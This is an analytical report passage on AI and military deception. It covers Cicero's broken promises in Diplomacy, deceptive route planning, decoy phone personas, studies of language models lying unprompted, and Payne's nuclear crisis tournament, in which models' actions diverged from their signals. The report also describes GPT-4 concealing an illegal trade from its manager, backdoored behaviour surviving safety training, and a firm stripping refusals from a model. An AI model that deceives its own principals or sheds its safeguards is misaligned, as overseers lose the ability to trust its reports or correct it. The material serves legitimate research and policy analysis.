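*AI Deception* (2023), an earlier survey with the same main title as the Peking University one, found deception more serious than changed plans in Meta's own game records. In one game, Cicero assured England that it would protect the North Sea, then told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. In another, after its computers went down for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. These selected examples show that Cicero could deceive, but not how often it did.

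In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20. They used software to extract the moves that players promised in their messages and compare them with the moves the players made, to measure how often the two differed.

| Sender and receiver | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
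|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By this measure Cicero mostly kept its promises, and broke them less often than people did. But the measure is rough, because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real, and it missed about three in ten of the real ones. It also could not detect false promises of alliance, only false promises about particular moves.

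Cicero looks better when broken commitments are counted per message because it wrote about 205 messages per seat in each game, compared with 107 for a person. Counting its messages to other copies of itself, it broke about 1.3 commitments per seat, nearly as many as the roughly 1.4 that people broke.

Deception also did not win Cicero its games. In 180 further games between copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues let some copies communicate and silenced the others. The best form of communication gained a copy 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, and the true effect could easily have been zero. Starting as France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. Cicero succeeded in 10.9 per cent of its attempts to persuade people, about half the rate at which people persuaded each other. Its victories are therefore good evidence that machines can plan moves, but not that they can talk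 an enemy into a mistake.

The players knew that a program was taking part, and they judged 14.4 per cent of its messages to be lies, against 7.1 per cent of messages from people. They were mostly wrong, and they suspected the program whether or not it was telling the truth, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to run a network of artificial agents.

### What games leave out

A game has fixed rules and both players know every legal move, but in war an enemy can learn the truth through a channel that the deceiver never considered. A general also depends on what his analysts choose to pass on, unlike a Stratego player, who sees the board directly. The result of a military deception can also be less clear than the score of a game. Historians still disagree, for example, about how many German divisions Fortitude held in place.

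The largest difference may be how much a program can practice. Straka and colleagues' simulator produces over 40 million frames a second on one processor, and Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems that can be simulated quickly and accurately. Nobody has such a simulator of the German high command in 1944. A war game allows repeated practice, but the program then learns to deceive its designers' imitation of the enemy.

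The kind of deception also differs. Equilibrium play protects against the worst possible opponent but does not exploit a particular opponent's mistakes. Suppose a defender can guard only one of two equal sites, Calais and Normandy, and guards Calais nine times in ten because he is convinced the attack will come there. An equilibrium attacker strikes each site half the time and succeeds half the time. An attacker who knows what the defender believes strikes Normandy and succeeds nine times in ten. This sort of misdirection depends on Magruder's principle and on knowledge of one person's beliefs, which a system does not gain by playing millions of games against itself.

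Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)*, a report from the U.S. Army's research laboratory, called existing algorithms "woefully inadequate for complex decision-making". Part of that judgement is now out of date, because results in Stratego and similar games have since shown that hidden information on a large scale is no longer a barrier. The report's other criticisms still apply, since a war game can have several players on each side and changing rules, and it may be unclear which earlier action led to a success.

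### Routes that mislead

Research on deceptive path planning is narrower than research on games but closer to the work of a military staff. The planner has to move something to a destination while an observer tries to guess where it is going. In 2017 Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina built on the idea that an observer expects travellers to be efficient, so each detour from the efficient route to a destination makes that destination less plausible.

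In an invented example, a convoy on a square grid of roads is heading for depot A, 10 kilometres north and 3 west of its starting point. Depot B is 10 north and 3 east. If the convoy first drives 10 kilometres due north, it stays on a shortest route to both depots, so an observer cannot tell which one is its destination. The ambiguity adds no distance to the trip.

To suggest that it is heading for depot B, the convoy can first drive 3 kilometres east and then turn north. This makes the trip to A 6 kilometres longer than necessary, but it is still a shortest route to B. Suppose each wasted kilometre divides the observer's odds on a destination by about 1.65, which is e^0.5. The 6-kilometre detour then makes B about 20 times as likely as A in the observer's estimate, which gives B a probability of about 95 per cent. The convoy can continue to B before turning west without adding any more distance.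 The planner can thus measure the extra fuel and time that misdirection requires, here enough for 6 kilometres, and compare them with what ambiguity requires.

The method assumes that the observer sees the convoy, considers the same two depots and reasons as the model predicts. An observer who expects a trick will treat a conspicuous turn east as a sign that the convoy is going to the other depot. The basic version optimises only what the observer believes, so the planner would still have to work out what the enemy will do with that belief, as Camilla showed in 1941.

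### Machine-written courses of action

In three 2025 experiments called DASH, the U.S. Air Force compared courses of action written by software with those written by people. In the second experiment, human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans for striking a set of targets, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

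Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* is more favourable, reporting that the software was as accurate as the people. Both accounts can be true if the human plans were also often flawed. It adds that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, a staff would receive about 300 solutions to each problem, 90 of them faulty. Checking all 300 at one a minute would take five hours.

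In the third experiment, 97 per cent of the best software's plans were viable, Henley reports for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Human teams took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. This compares the best of several machines with typical people, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) gives further reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the operators under stress. The company that scored 97 per cent had converted all the briefing material into a form its software could read. Writing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning.

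Viability means that the aircraft have enough fuel and the weapons suit the targets. The published results do not include a score for whether an enemy would have expected the plan. A planner that always recommends the highest-scoring option may be easy to predict, especially if the enemy runs similar software from its opponent's position.

The plans a staff rejects are useful for deception. A credible deception story describes something the enemy thinks the other side could do, and a long list of viable alternatives provides such stories. Calais was one such alternative in 1944, but the landing at Brest that the Allies simulated in 1943 was beyond the range of their fighters. Software that checks plans for viability would find that flaw in seconds.

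### No test of a deception plan

As of early December 2026, nobody had published a test that scores an AI on devising a military deception plan. In such a test, the system would choose a target and the enemy action to induce, write a story, assign it to channels and revise it based on feedback. The evaluators would then measure what an opposing staff did.

Hung and colleagues described a deception task in a simplified war game. Soldiers fire missiles through one of two gaps in a wall to draw the enemy's attention while tanks go through the other. They proposed this as a challenge for future AI and reported no score. The agent they did test copied the habits of five human players and won between 77 and 89 per cent of its games, but its opponents moved at random.

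Research on automated planning provides little evidence about how AI systems plan deception. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a design that covers the planning process from studying the battlefield to choosing a plan, and note that secrecy limits public evaluation of complete systems. On deceptive game programs, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, describe their earlier review of 18 papers. It found no common measures of success, and 39 per cent of the papers did not formally define deception. Experiments with language models in simulated crises record whether the models bluff, which is a different skill from planning a deception operation against a particular headquarters.

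A proper test would also be expensive. If human planners fooled the opposing staff in half of war games and an AI did so in 70 per cent, reliably detecting the difference would take about 90 games with human planners and 90 with the AI. Every game would need a fresh opposing staff, since one that had already seen the trick would be harder to fool. Armed forces may have run smaller tests in secret.

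### Invented people with phones

The most specific public plan to use AI for deception concerns mobile phones. A phone constantly gives off data, such as its location and identifying numbers, which an enemy can use to follow a person's routine and notice when it changes. In September 2026 the Pentagon invited small companies to propose AI-generated "personalities" for decoy phones (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated 'personalities' for decoy cellphones*). These should look like real people to enemy software that searches phone traffic for patterns. The invitation, which closed on 21 October, is not evidence that anyone can supply such personalities.

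In 1944 the Allies needed a large force of radio operators to imitate an army, and Garbo's handlers had to keep track of his invented sub-agents. Language models could greatly reduce this labor because they can write messages in a consistent voice for each of hundreds of characters. Nine convincing decoys around one real phone would reduce an observer's chance of picking the real one to one in ten.

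The decoys must stay convincing. If each one makes a revealing mistake on 1 per cent of days, such as appearing in two cities within an hour, it has a 40 per cent chance of making none in 90 days. Only three or four of the nine would then still be credible, and the observer's chance of picking the real phone would be more than one in five. This assumes the mistakes are independent. Decoys run by the same software may share a habit, such as charging at the same hour, and an enemy who identified one could then find them all. Someone also has to carry the phones around, because a street camera can show that nobody is doing so.

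### Is deception AI's "killer app"?

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), two researchers at RAND, argued in *Military Deception* that better information technology would favour the side that hides over the side that searches, contrary to what planners had expected for decades. They suggested that deception might prove to be AI's "killer app", the use that makes a technology indispensable.

One proposal for automating deception uses generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes, another tries to spot them, and each improves against the other. The method had already produced photographs of people who do not exist, and the proposal's proponents thought it could also produce false sensor signatures of military targets. They also imagined images that make no sense to people or software, which an army might reproduce on the battlefield with decoys, false radio traffic and carefully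 arranged real equipment. They called an automated planner for this a "fog of war machine".

The hider has two advantages over the searcher. He knows his own forces and can collect as much data on them as he likes, whereas the searcher has scarce, noisy and possibly false data. The searcher's fusion software also has to use approximations, which sometimes give wrong answers, and the hider can look for the conditions that cause these errors. The hider can also add signs of fakery to his genuine signals, so that the searcher never gets a clean example of a genuine signal to compare with the fakes.

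War on the Rocks' *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* agrees that AI will allow deception of a new quality and quantity. Skepticism about deception has a long history. Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist, regarded it as a last resort, and Geist and Blumenthal concede that it takes effort away from fighting and can be worse than useless if the enemy sees through it. Others expect new sensors to leave armies with nowhere to hide.

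The experiments since 2019 suggest a more basic difficulty. A generator learns to beat the detector its own side trained it against, but its fakes need to beat the enemy's detector. The tests of printed camouflage showed that a pattern that defeats one recognition model may hardly affect another. Knowing everything about his own tanks doesn't tell a hider which model the enemy is using.

The poker formula suggests another limit. In it, the right share of bluffs depends on the stakes, not on the cost of producing a bluff. Cheaper fakes help an army that has been bluffing too little. If it bluffs more than the right share, the enemy does best to ignore its threats. That can still be useful, since an enemy who has stopped reacting will also ignore the real attack. But he may instead treat every signal as real and strike early, and the army has limited control over which he does.

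Geist and Blumenthal's claim is most plausible for ambiguity deception. A commander who wants the enemy to face ten possible threats instead of two needs volume and variety, which software is good at producing. He also needs less feedback, because many different enemy reactions would suit him. Misdirection requires time, trusted channels and knowledge of a particular enemy commander's beliefs, and AI shortens only the staff work. Seven years after the essay, the public record of battlefield deception still consists mostly of foam drones, wooden launchers and recorded voices, while AI's proven military use is finding targets. Deception may become an equally important use of AI, but nobody has demonstrated this.

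### Deception without instructions

Language models can also deceive when nobody has asked them to. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested 18 models in a simple game, using prompts that did not mention deception. The model privately chose A or B and then sent a message to another player, who chose next. In the competitive version, the model scored only if the two choices matched, and the other player scored only if they differed. A model that had chosen A could gain by claiming to have chosen B. Each model played each version 144 times.

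All 18 models misstated their choice in at least some versions. Eleven did so significantly more often when the message could still influence the other player than when that player had already chosen. Eleven also did so more often in the competitive game than in one where nobody could score. Only four models showed a significant difference between the competitive game and a cooperative one. Models trained to reason at length misstated their choices more often than their ordinary counterparts.

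The highest rate in the competitive game was about 50 per cent, as theory would predict for an ideal player. A player who always lies is as informative as one who always tells the truth, because the listener can reverse the message. Taylor and Bergen think it would take much stronger evidence to show that the models had reasoned this out. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the games were artificial.

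In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave 38 models a transcript of a party game in which the model was the secret leader of one team and the other players demanded to know its side. Every model lied at least once. This is weaker evidence because some models had only two trials and lying is the point of such games.

An AI system used for military deception could also deceive its own side. In a 2023 simulation by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played a stock trader under pressure to perform. It often traded on an illegal tip and then concealed the reason from its manager. A deception planner scored on its commander's satisfaction has a similar incentive to report that the enemy believes the story. Earlier intelligence staffs had the same problem with human agents, but they could compare one agent's reports with another's. A headquarters that uses a single model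 for both planning and assessment cannot make that comparison.

A headquarters would want a model that misleads the enemy on request but never its own staff. Instructions help to some extent. When Taylor and Bergen reminded the models that lying is morally wrong, eight of the 18 misstated their choices significantly less often. GPT-4 Turbo stopped entirely, while Llama 3 70B kept doing so at a fairly high rate. DeLeeuw and colleagues tried to stop one model from lying by suppressing internal features that other software had labelled as related to deception, but the model still lied.

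Reversing the training may be harder still. Starace and colleagues cite an experiment by Evan Hubinger and others, who trained models to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared and then applied standard safety training. The behaviour survived, and one kind of training taught the models to hide it better. An army that taught a model to deceive could not assume that it could remove the skill later.

### Refusals

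Commercial developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, which can hinder military work. In 2026 researchers at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds language models for armed forces, tested 31 public models on questions written by veterans of the U.S. Army and special forces. The most restrictive model refused about 98 per cent. When the company altered one of its own models to remove the refusals, the share of questions it answered rose by about 66 percentage points, and its performance on other military tasks fell only slightly. EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in showing that public models are unsuitable, but refusal rates varied enough that a headquarters could probably find one that refuses less often.

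The questions covered military work in general, so they do not measure how often models refuse to plan a deception. Models may refuse such requests less often than requests about explosives, because a deception plan consists largely of ordinary staff work such as timetables, radio scripts and lists of what the enemy can see. A user can also present the request as a war game or military history. The models that lied in DeLeeuw and colleagues' party game were doing what the game rewarded, and a model may not be able to tell whether the army in a planning exercise is real.

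## Deception by language models in simulated crises

Simulated crises resemble the work of a headquarters more closely than party games do, because the models act for states that threaten and attack each other over many turns. In an early example from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran five language models through a 14-day crisis in which eight copies of a model each led an invented country. Every day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models escalated at first, and their escalations followed no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were nonetheless more common, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers, though they appeared with most of the models.

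Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The experts and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' choices. The models also played much the same whether the prompt described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, which is a concern for anyone who wants a model to imitate a particular enemy commander.

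### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) designed a game that measures whether a state does what it announced, which neither of the earlier studies measured. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. One had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

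On each turn, a model assesses the situation and the rival's honesty, then forecasts the rival's next move. It then issues a signal declaring what its state will do and chooses an action, which need not match the signal. Both sides move at once.

The models pick from 30 options described in words. Payne scores each option, but the models do not see the scores. A return to pre-crisis positions scores 0, a full-scale conventional assault 80, a tactical nuclear strike 450 and a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities 1,000. The side with the higher-scoring action gains territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a large enough lead wins the game.

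### How often actions matched signals

Payne counts a signal as honest if the action's score is within 50 points of the signal's. By that rule, the models' actions matched their signals about 70 per cent of the time.

| Model | Matched | Action above signal | Action below signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

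Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at scores below 200, but exceeded them 70 per cent of the time between 200 and 500 and 60 per cent of the time above 500. Payne thinks that Claude built trust while little was at stake and exploited it later. In one game it signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) and then threatened to destroy the rival's cities (850). *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), an article for his university, quotes Claude's private reasoning that the rival probably expected restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

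The scoring, which uses a 50-point rule to judge whether actions match signals, exaggerates the contrast between low and high stakes. Most neighbouring conventional options are ten points apart, while neighbouring nuclear options are mostly 75 to 150 points apart. A state that signals large exercises (40) and launches a full-scale assault (80) therefore counts as honest, and so would Egypt when it deceived Israel in 1973. At nuclear levels, a difference of one step usually counts as a mismatch. Payne also appears to have grouped the turns by the action taken, and a high action leaves more options for a signal below it than above it. Claude did often go further than it had signalled at nuclear levels, but its reliability at low levels may be partly an effect of the 50-point rule.

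A false signal also has to reach the target before he decides. Payne's detailed description of the game has neither side seeing the other's signal until the turn is over, when it appears next to the action. If so, a signal could not mislead the rival about the action it accompanied, only affect how far the rival trusted later signals. (Elsewhere he describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn, which conflicts with this.)

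### Deadlines

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 reached a score of 450 in one of its five open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. Chance would produce such a lopsided split less than 1 per cent of the time. Payne gives the open-ended rate as 17 per cent, counting GPT-5.2's game against itself twice.

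In a game against Gemini with a 20-turn deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional assault. Gemini identified a pattern of mismatches between GPT-5.2's signals and its actions, and forecast an all-out conventional effort for turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes (725). Payne writes that GPT-5.2 had "weaponized" its reputation for restraint.

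However, GPT-5.2's signal on turn 19 was also 725, so it had announced exactly what it chose. Gemini had learned to discount warnings, as people do after false alarms, but there is little evidence that GPT-5.2 intended to cause this. GPT-5.2 showed the same restraint in games where it never struck, and Payne leaves open whether the surprise was intentional.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from the deadline, because the scenarios with deadlines had more alarming instructions. In one, the models read that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the two influences, but he reports that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in earlier rounds of the first of these scenarios, when the game did not enforce the deadline.

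Payne's game ends at the deadline, so a player who knows which turn is last has no reason to fear what the other side will do next. A government that used nuclear weapons to meet a deadline would still have to deal with what happened afterward.

### Accidents and the 95 per cent

Payne added accidents to imitate the confusion of war. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, even if it only announced that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the software would replace the action with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced learned that this was an accident. Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games.

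The prompts invited the models to consider telling the rival about their accidents, but none did so explicitly. The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move it was about to make, which is closer to military deception than silence alone.

Accidents in the tournament could only escalate a crisis. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post, points out that they caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars, yet Payne's totals count these accidents as the models' behaviour. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less escalatory action. Gemini chose the third war deliberately, in the scenario that called for decisive nuclear action.

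Payne's most quoted result is that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 20 of 21 games, or 95 per cent. The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself. His count includes every action that scored 450 or more, but the options at 850 and 950 are threats. He also writes that three times a state threatened a strategic strike before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three games in which nobody used one later, the figure would fall to 17 of 21, or 81 per cent. That is still very high, although the forum post reads Payne's chart as showing that even the most aggressive model chose such options in at most 11 per cent of its actions. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the same percentage for a milder measure, games in which both sides at least made nuclear signals.

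Nuclear moves rarely made a rival back down. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after nuclear use. Payne's paper gives that figure for all 268 nuclear-level actions, including mere announcements. For actions that scored 450 or more, one of his tables shows de-escalation after four of 28.

No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something. The rules discouraged concessions because the side with the lower-scoring action lost territory.

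### Whether the models saw through each other

The models in Payne's study rated each other's credibility, but Payne did not directly score whether a model recognised a particular signal as false. Rivals rated Gemini's signals highly credible 21 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Claude and 52 per cent for GPT-5.2, so they noticed the least reliable player. They gave Claude and GPT-5.2 almost the same rating, even though Claude tended to exceed its signals and GPT-5.2 to fall short of them. The direction of the mismatch matters more than the overall rate of mismatches to a state deciding whether to prepare for an attack.

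The models' forecasts of their rivals' actions are a second, indirect measure. Claude's forecasts came within 50 points of the rival's action 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. The models underestimated the rival's action by 200 points or more on 6 to 11 per cent of turns. Payne gives no score for simply predicting that the rival would repeat its last move, which might have done about as well.

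His most striking example of a failed forecast is weaker than it looks. Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide a real strategic strike, but forecast only a nuclear threat, and the game ended in strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had in fact chosen a threat, in the form of a final warning, which an accident turned into an attack. Gemini underestimated how severe the threat would be but correctly predicted that GPT-5.2 would choose one.

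### What the game invites

Payne calls the models' deception spontaneous because nobody told them to deceive, but the game encourages it. Players choose a signal and an action separately, and the game rewards the side that escalates further. The instructions also describe one of the two leaders as cunning and unpredictable, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". Gemini was repeating these instructions when it wrote that it used this style as a tool. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own pattern. Gemini cited unpredictability as a strategy on 29 per cent of turns, Claude on 14 per cent and GPT-5.2 on none. This is good evidence that the models differ from each other, but it does not show how often any of them would deceive in a game that did not encourage it.

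No people played the game, so the results cannot show whether the models lied or used nuclear weapons more than people would have under the same rules. Payne compares the models with real leaders, who have avoided nuclear use since 1945, but those leaders were not playing for points. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) included human participants in a different set of simulations. The severity of actions rose from the first round to the second for both people and models, and the people were in the middle of the range.

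Playing a leader also differs from advising one. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) distinguishes chatbots that advise, systems that suggest courses of action but cannot carry them out, and agents that act on their own. Payne's players are closest to the agents, but they also have a leader's personal reputation to protect. An adviser could still mislead its own commander by slanting its advice, but Payne's game does not include a commander whom the models advise.

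### The same model in other tests

Two studies from August 2026 included GPT-5.2 and show how much its behaviour depends on the test. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move of a board game against a rival that could not retaliate, and told them in the prompt that the leadership expected to win. Several models had refused when asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine answered when the question was framed as a game move.

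In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of several options to a real state. Experts wrote the 151 scenarios, and each model answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers in all. Depending on the model, 8 to 22 per cent of answers to the escalation questions recommended threatening nuclear force, but answers rarely recommended using it.

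| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 1 of 5 games (score of 450 or more) |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a state for 12 to 20 turns | 8 of 8 games (score of 450 or more) |
| Touchent | Advise on the last move of a game, with no retaliation possible | 93 to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend an option to a real state | Under 2% of answers |

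The rows count different things, so they do not form a scale. They do rule out describing GPT-5.2 as simply cautious or simply aggressive.

Small changes to a test can affect the results as much as the type of test. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of Touchent's English runs but in none of the Japanese ones. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, a model gave the same answer in all five identical runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne ran each pairing of models only about once in each scenario, so a second tournament could well have different winners.

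Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne tested, and his results cannot simply be extended to them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in 38 games and found that cooperation declined across generations of OpenAI's models and rose across Google's. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight later models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion. Later models are therefore still sensitive to framing, but the study used a different game and does not replicate Payne's findings on signals.

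### The case for the method

Payne argues that strategy depends on what each side believes about the other, and that a single question cannot show a reputation forming or someone exploiting it. There have been few nuclear crises to study and experiments on people are expensive, but language models can play thousands of games. Because the models must write down an assessment and a forecast before they choose, Payne's tournament also produced about 780,000 words of reasoning to compare with their actions. He does not propose letting language models make nuclear decisions. He accepts that such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against known patterns of human behaviour, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

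Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, praise the design but think it a mistake to call such games wargames. They argue that a wargame studies human judgement under pressure, while a game between models produces data only about models. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because published nuclear strategy covers threats much more than backing down. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data.

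Their objection is a strong argument against using Payne's results to predict what a human leader would do. It matters less to a headquarters deciding whether to install one of these models, because the headquarters needs data about the model.

### What a planning staff could learn

Armies may soon use language models in a role close to the one Payne gave them. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, an American prototype meant to draft operational plans and automatically wargame courses of action. In those wargames, software would presumably play the enemy.

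A staff with such a system could run the same crisis with and without a deadline, or for different countries, and see whether the advice changes. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. The test does not show whether this difference reflects real doctrine or a stereotype. A staff that has a model play the enemy therefore risks planning against a stereotype instead of the enemy's real doctrine.

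The staff should also put the same question to the model more than once. If a model proposes a certain enemy reaction one time in five, a single run will miss it 80 per cent of the time, while ten runs have an 89 per cent chance of producing it at least once. Repeated runs could help deception planners, who need a list of everything the enemy might do if he believed the story. Such a list might have included the Italian withdrawal into Eritrea that ruined Camilla in 1941. However, the share of runs in which a reaction appears is not the probability that the enemy will choose it.

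Payne's game could not test deception that relies on false evidence. It shows each side's actions accurately at the end of every turn and gives both sides an assessment of the other's forces, so a player can lie only about its intentions. Players cannot build a dummy army, plant a document or run a double agent, and no analysts interpret the evidence for the leader, so an operation like Fortitude would be impossible.

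Panda and Reddie would rather have models write scenarios, answer players' requests for information and analyse the notes afterwards, while people make the decisions. To test a deception plan this way, a staff would have an officer who does not know the plan play the enemy commander, and show him only what the planned channels would deliver.

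## Deception, false warning and escalation

Most of the deceivers described so far were already at war, so when a deception failed, they lost troops or an opportunity. Between states at peace, and especially between nuclear powers, a deception can do more harm if it succeeds than if it fails, because a target who believes an attack is coming may strike first.

Suppose a leader thinks there is a probability *p* that the enemy is about to attack. If he waits and the attack comes, he loses *S*. If he strikes first he loses *F*, which is smaller because he destroys some of the enemy's weapons before they can be used. Striking first looks better to him when *p* is greater than *F*/*S*. If it would only cut his losses from 100 to 90, he would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of the attack. If he thinks it would cut them to 30, he only needs to be more than 30 per cent sure. Real leaders don't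 calculate like this, and they can often wait for better evidence. But deception can affect both sides of the comparison, because false signs of an attack raise *p*, and a state that hides its own missiles raises *F* for an enemy considering a first strike.

### How a deception can start a fight

The target may mistake a feint or a show of force for a real attack. *A Cold War Conundrum*, Fischer's CIA history, describes how American aircraft began probing the edges of Soviet airspace in February 1981, partly to keep the Soviets guessing. Squadrons flew straight at the border and turned away at the last minute. In the spring of 1983, during a large Pacific exercise, Navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island. The Soviet air defence command went on alert and disciplined or dismissed some senior officers. On 1 September a Soviet fighter in the same region shot down a Korean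 airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. American intelligence eventually concluded that the Soviets had probably not known it was a civilian aircraft.

Egypt's repeated exercises before the 1973 war made Israeli officers slower to react, but the American probes seem to have made Soviet officers quicker, perhaps because their superiors had just punished colleagues for doing too little.

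A state may interpret a rival's exercise as cover for an attack, especially if it has used exercises as cover itself. In 1968 the Soviet Union used Warsaw Pact exercises to move troops into Czechoslovakia.

Decoys are meant to draw fire, but before a war, shooting at them risks escalation. In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, many of them Gerberas, the unarmed foam decoys that Russia sends over Ukraine. NATO fighters shot some down, and Poland called for emergency consultations with its allies. Whether Russia sent the drones into Poland on purpose is disputed. The defenders had to react before they could know that most of the drones carried no explosives.

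A third party can fake a threat from one state to another. In November 2008, during the terrorist attack on Mumbai, a man phoned Pakistan's president, claimed to be India's foreign minister and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert for about a day, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which later identified the caller as a militant in a Pakistani prison. Software that clones voices would make such an imitation easier. An article in War Room, the U.S. Army War College's online journal, describes a scenario in which hackers use a deepfake, a realistic AI-made imitation of a person, to launch a North Korean nuclear strike. There is no public evidence that a faked order would get past every check on a nuclear launch, as the scenario assumes. A fake that makes a government raise its alert level is more likely than one that launches a strike.

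The last danger is that the other side discovers a lie. In May 1960 the United States said that an aircraft lost over the Soviet Union had been studying the weather. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then revealed that the Soviets had captured the spy plane's pilot alive, and a summit in Paris collapsed within days. Being caught also makes a state's later assurances less credible. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a state's exercise hides an attack. If the state never lies, its assurance that the exercise is harmless removes the doubt. If it would give a false assurance half the time when planning an attack, the risk falls only to about 5 per cent. If it would always give one, the risk stays at 10 per cent.

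### RYAN's score

The Soviet programme RYAN, an acronym of the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", is the best-known attempt to use a computer to help warn of war. Much of what is public about it comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review for the White House that the United States declassified in 2015.

According to the review, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, developed the computer model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It had 40,000 weighted elements covering the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

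The model fixed the United States' combined power at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The experts thought a score of 60 would make the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike, and 70 would leave a comfortable margin. By 1984 the score was 45. At 40 the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior, and below that the KGB would tell the political leaders that it could no longer guarantee the country's security. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received results once a month.

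The score depended heavily on the weights. Suppose it used only two factors, and the Soviet Union had 90 per cent of America's military strength and 30 per cent of its economic strength. With equal weights, the Soviet Union would score 60 and be safe. If the economy counted for three-quarters of the total, the score would be 45. Nobody could check which weights were right, because there had never been a nuclear surprise attack to test them against.

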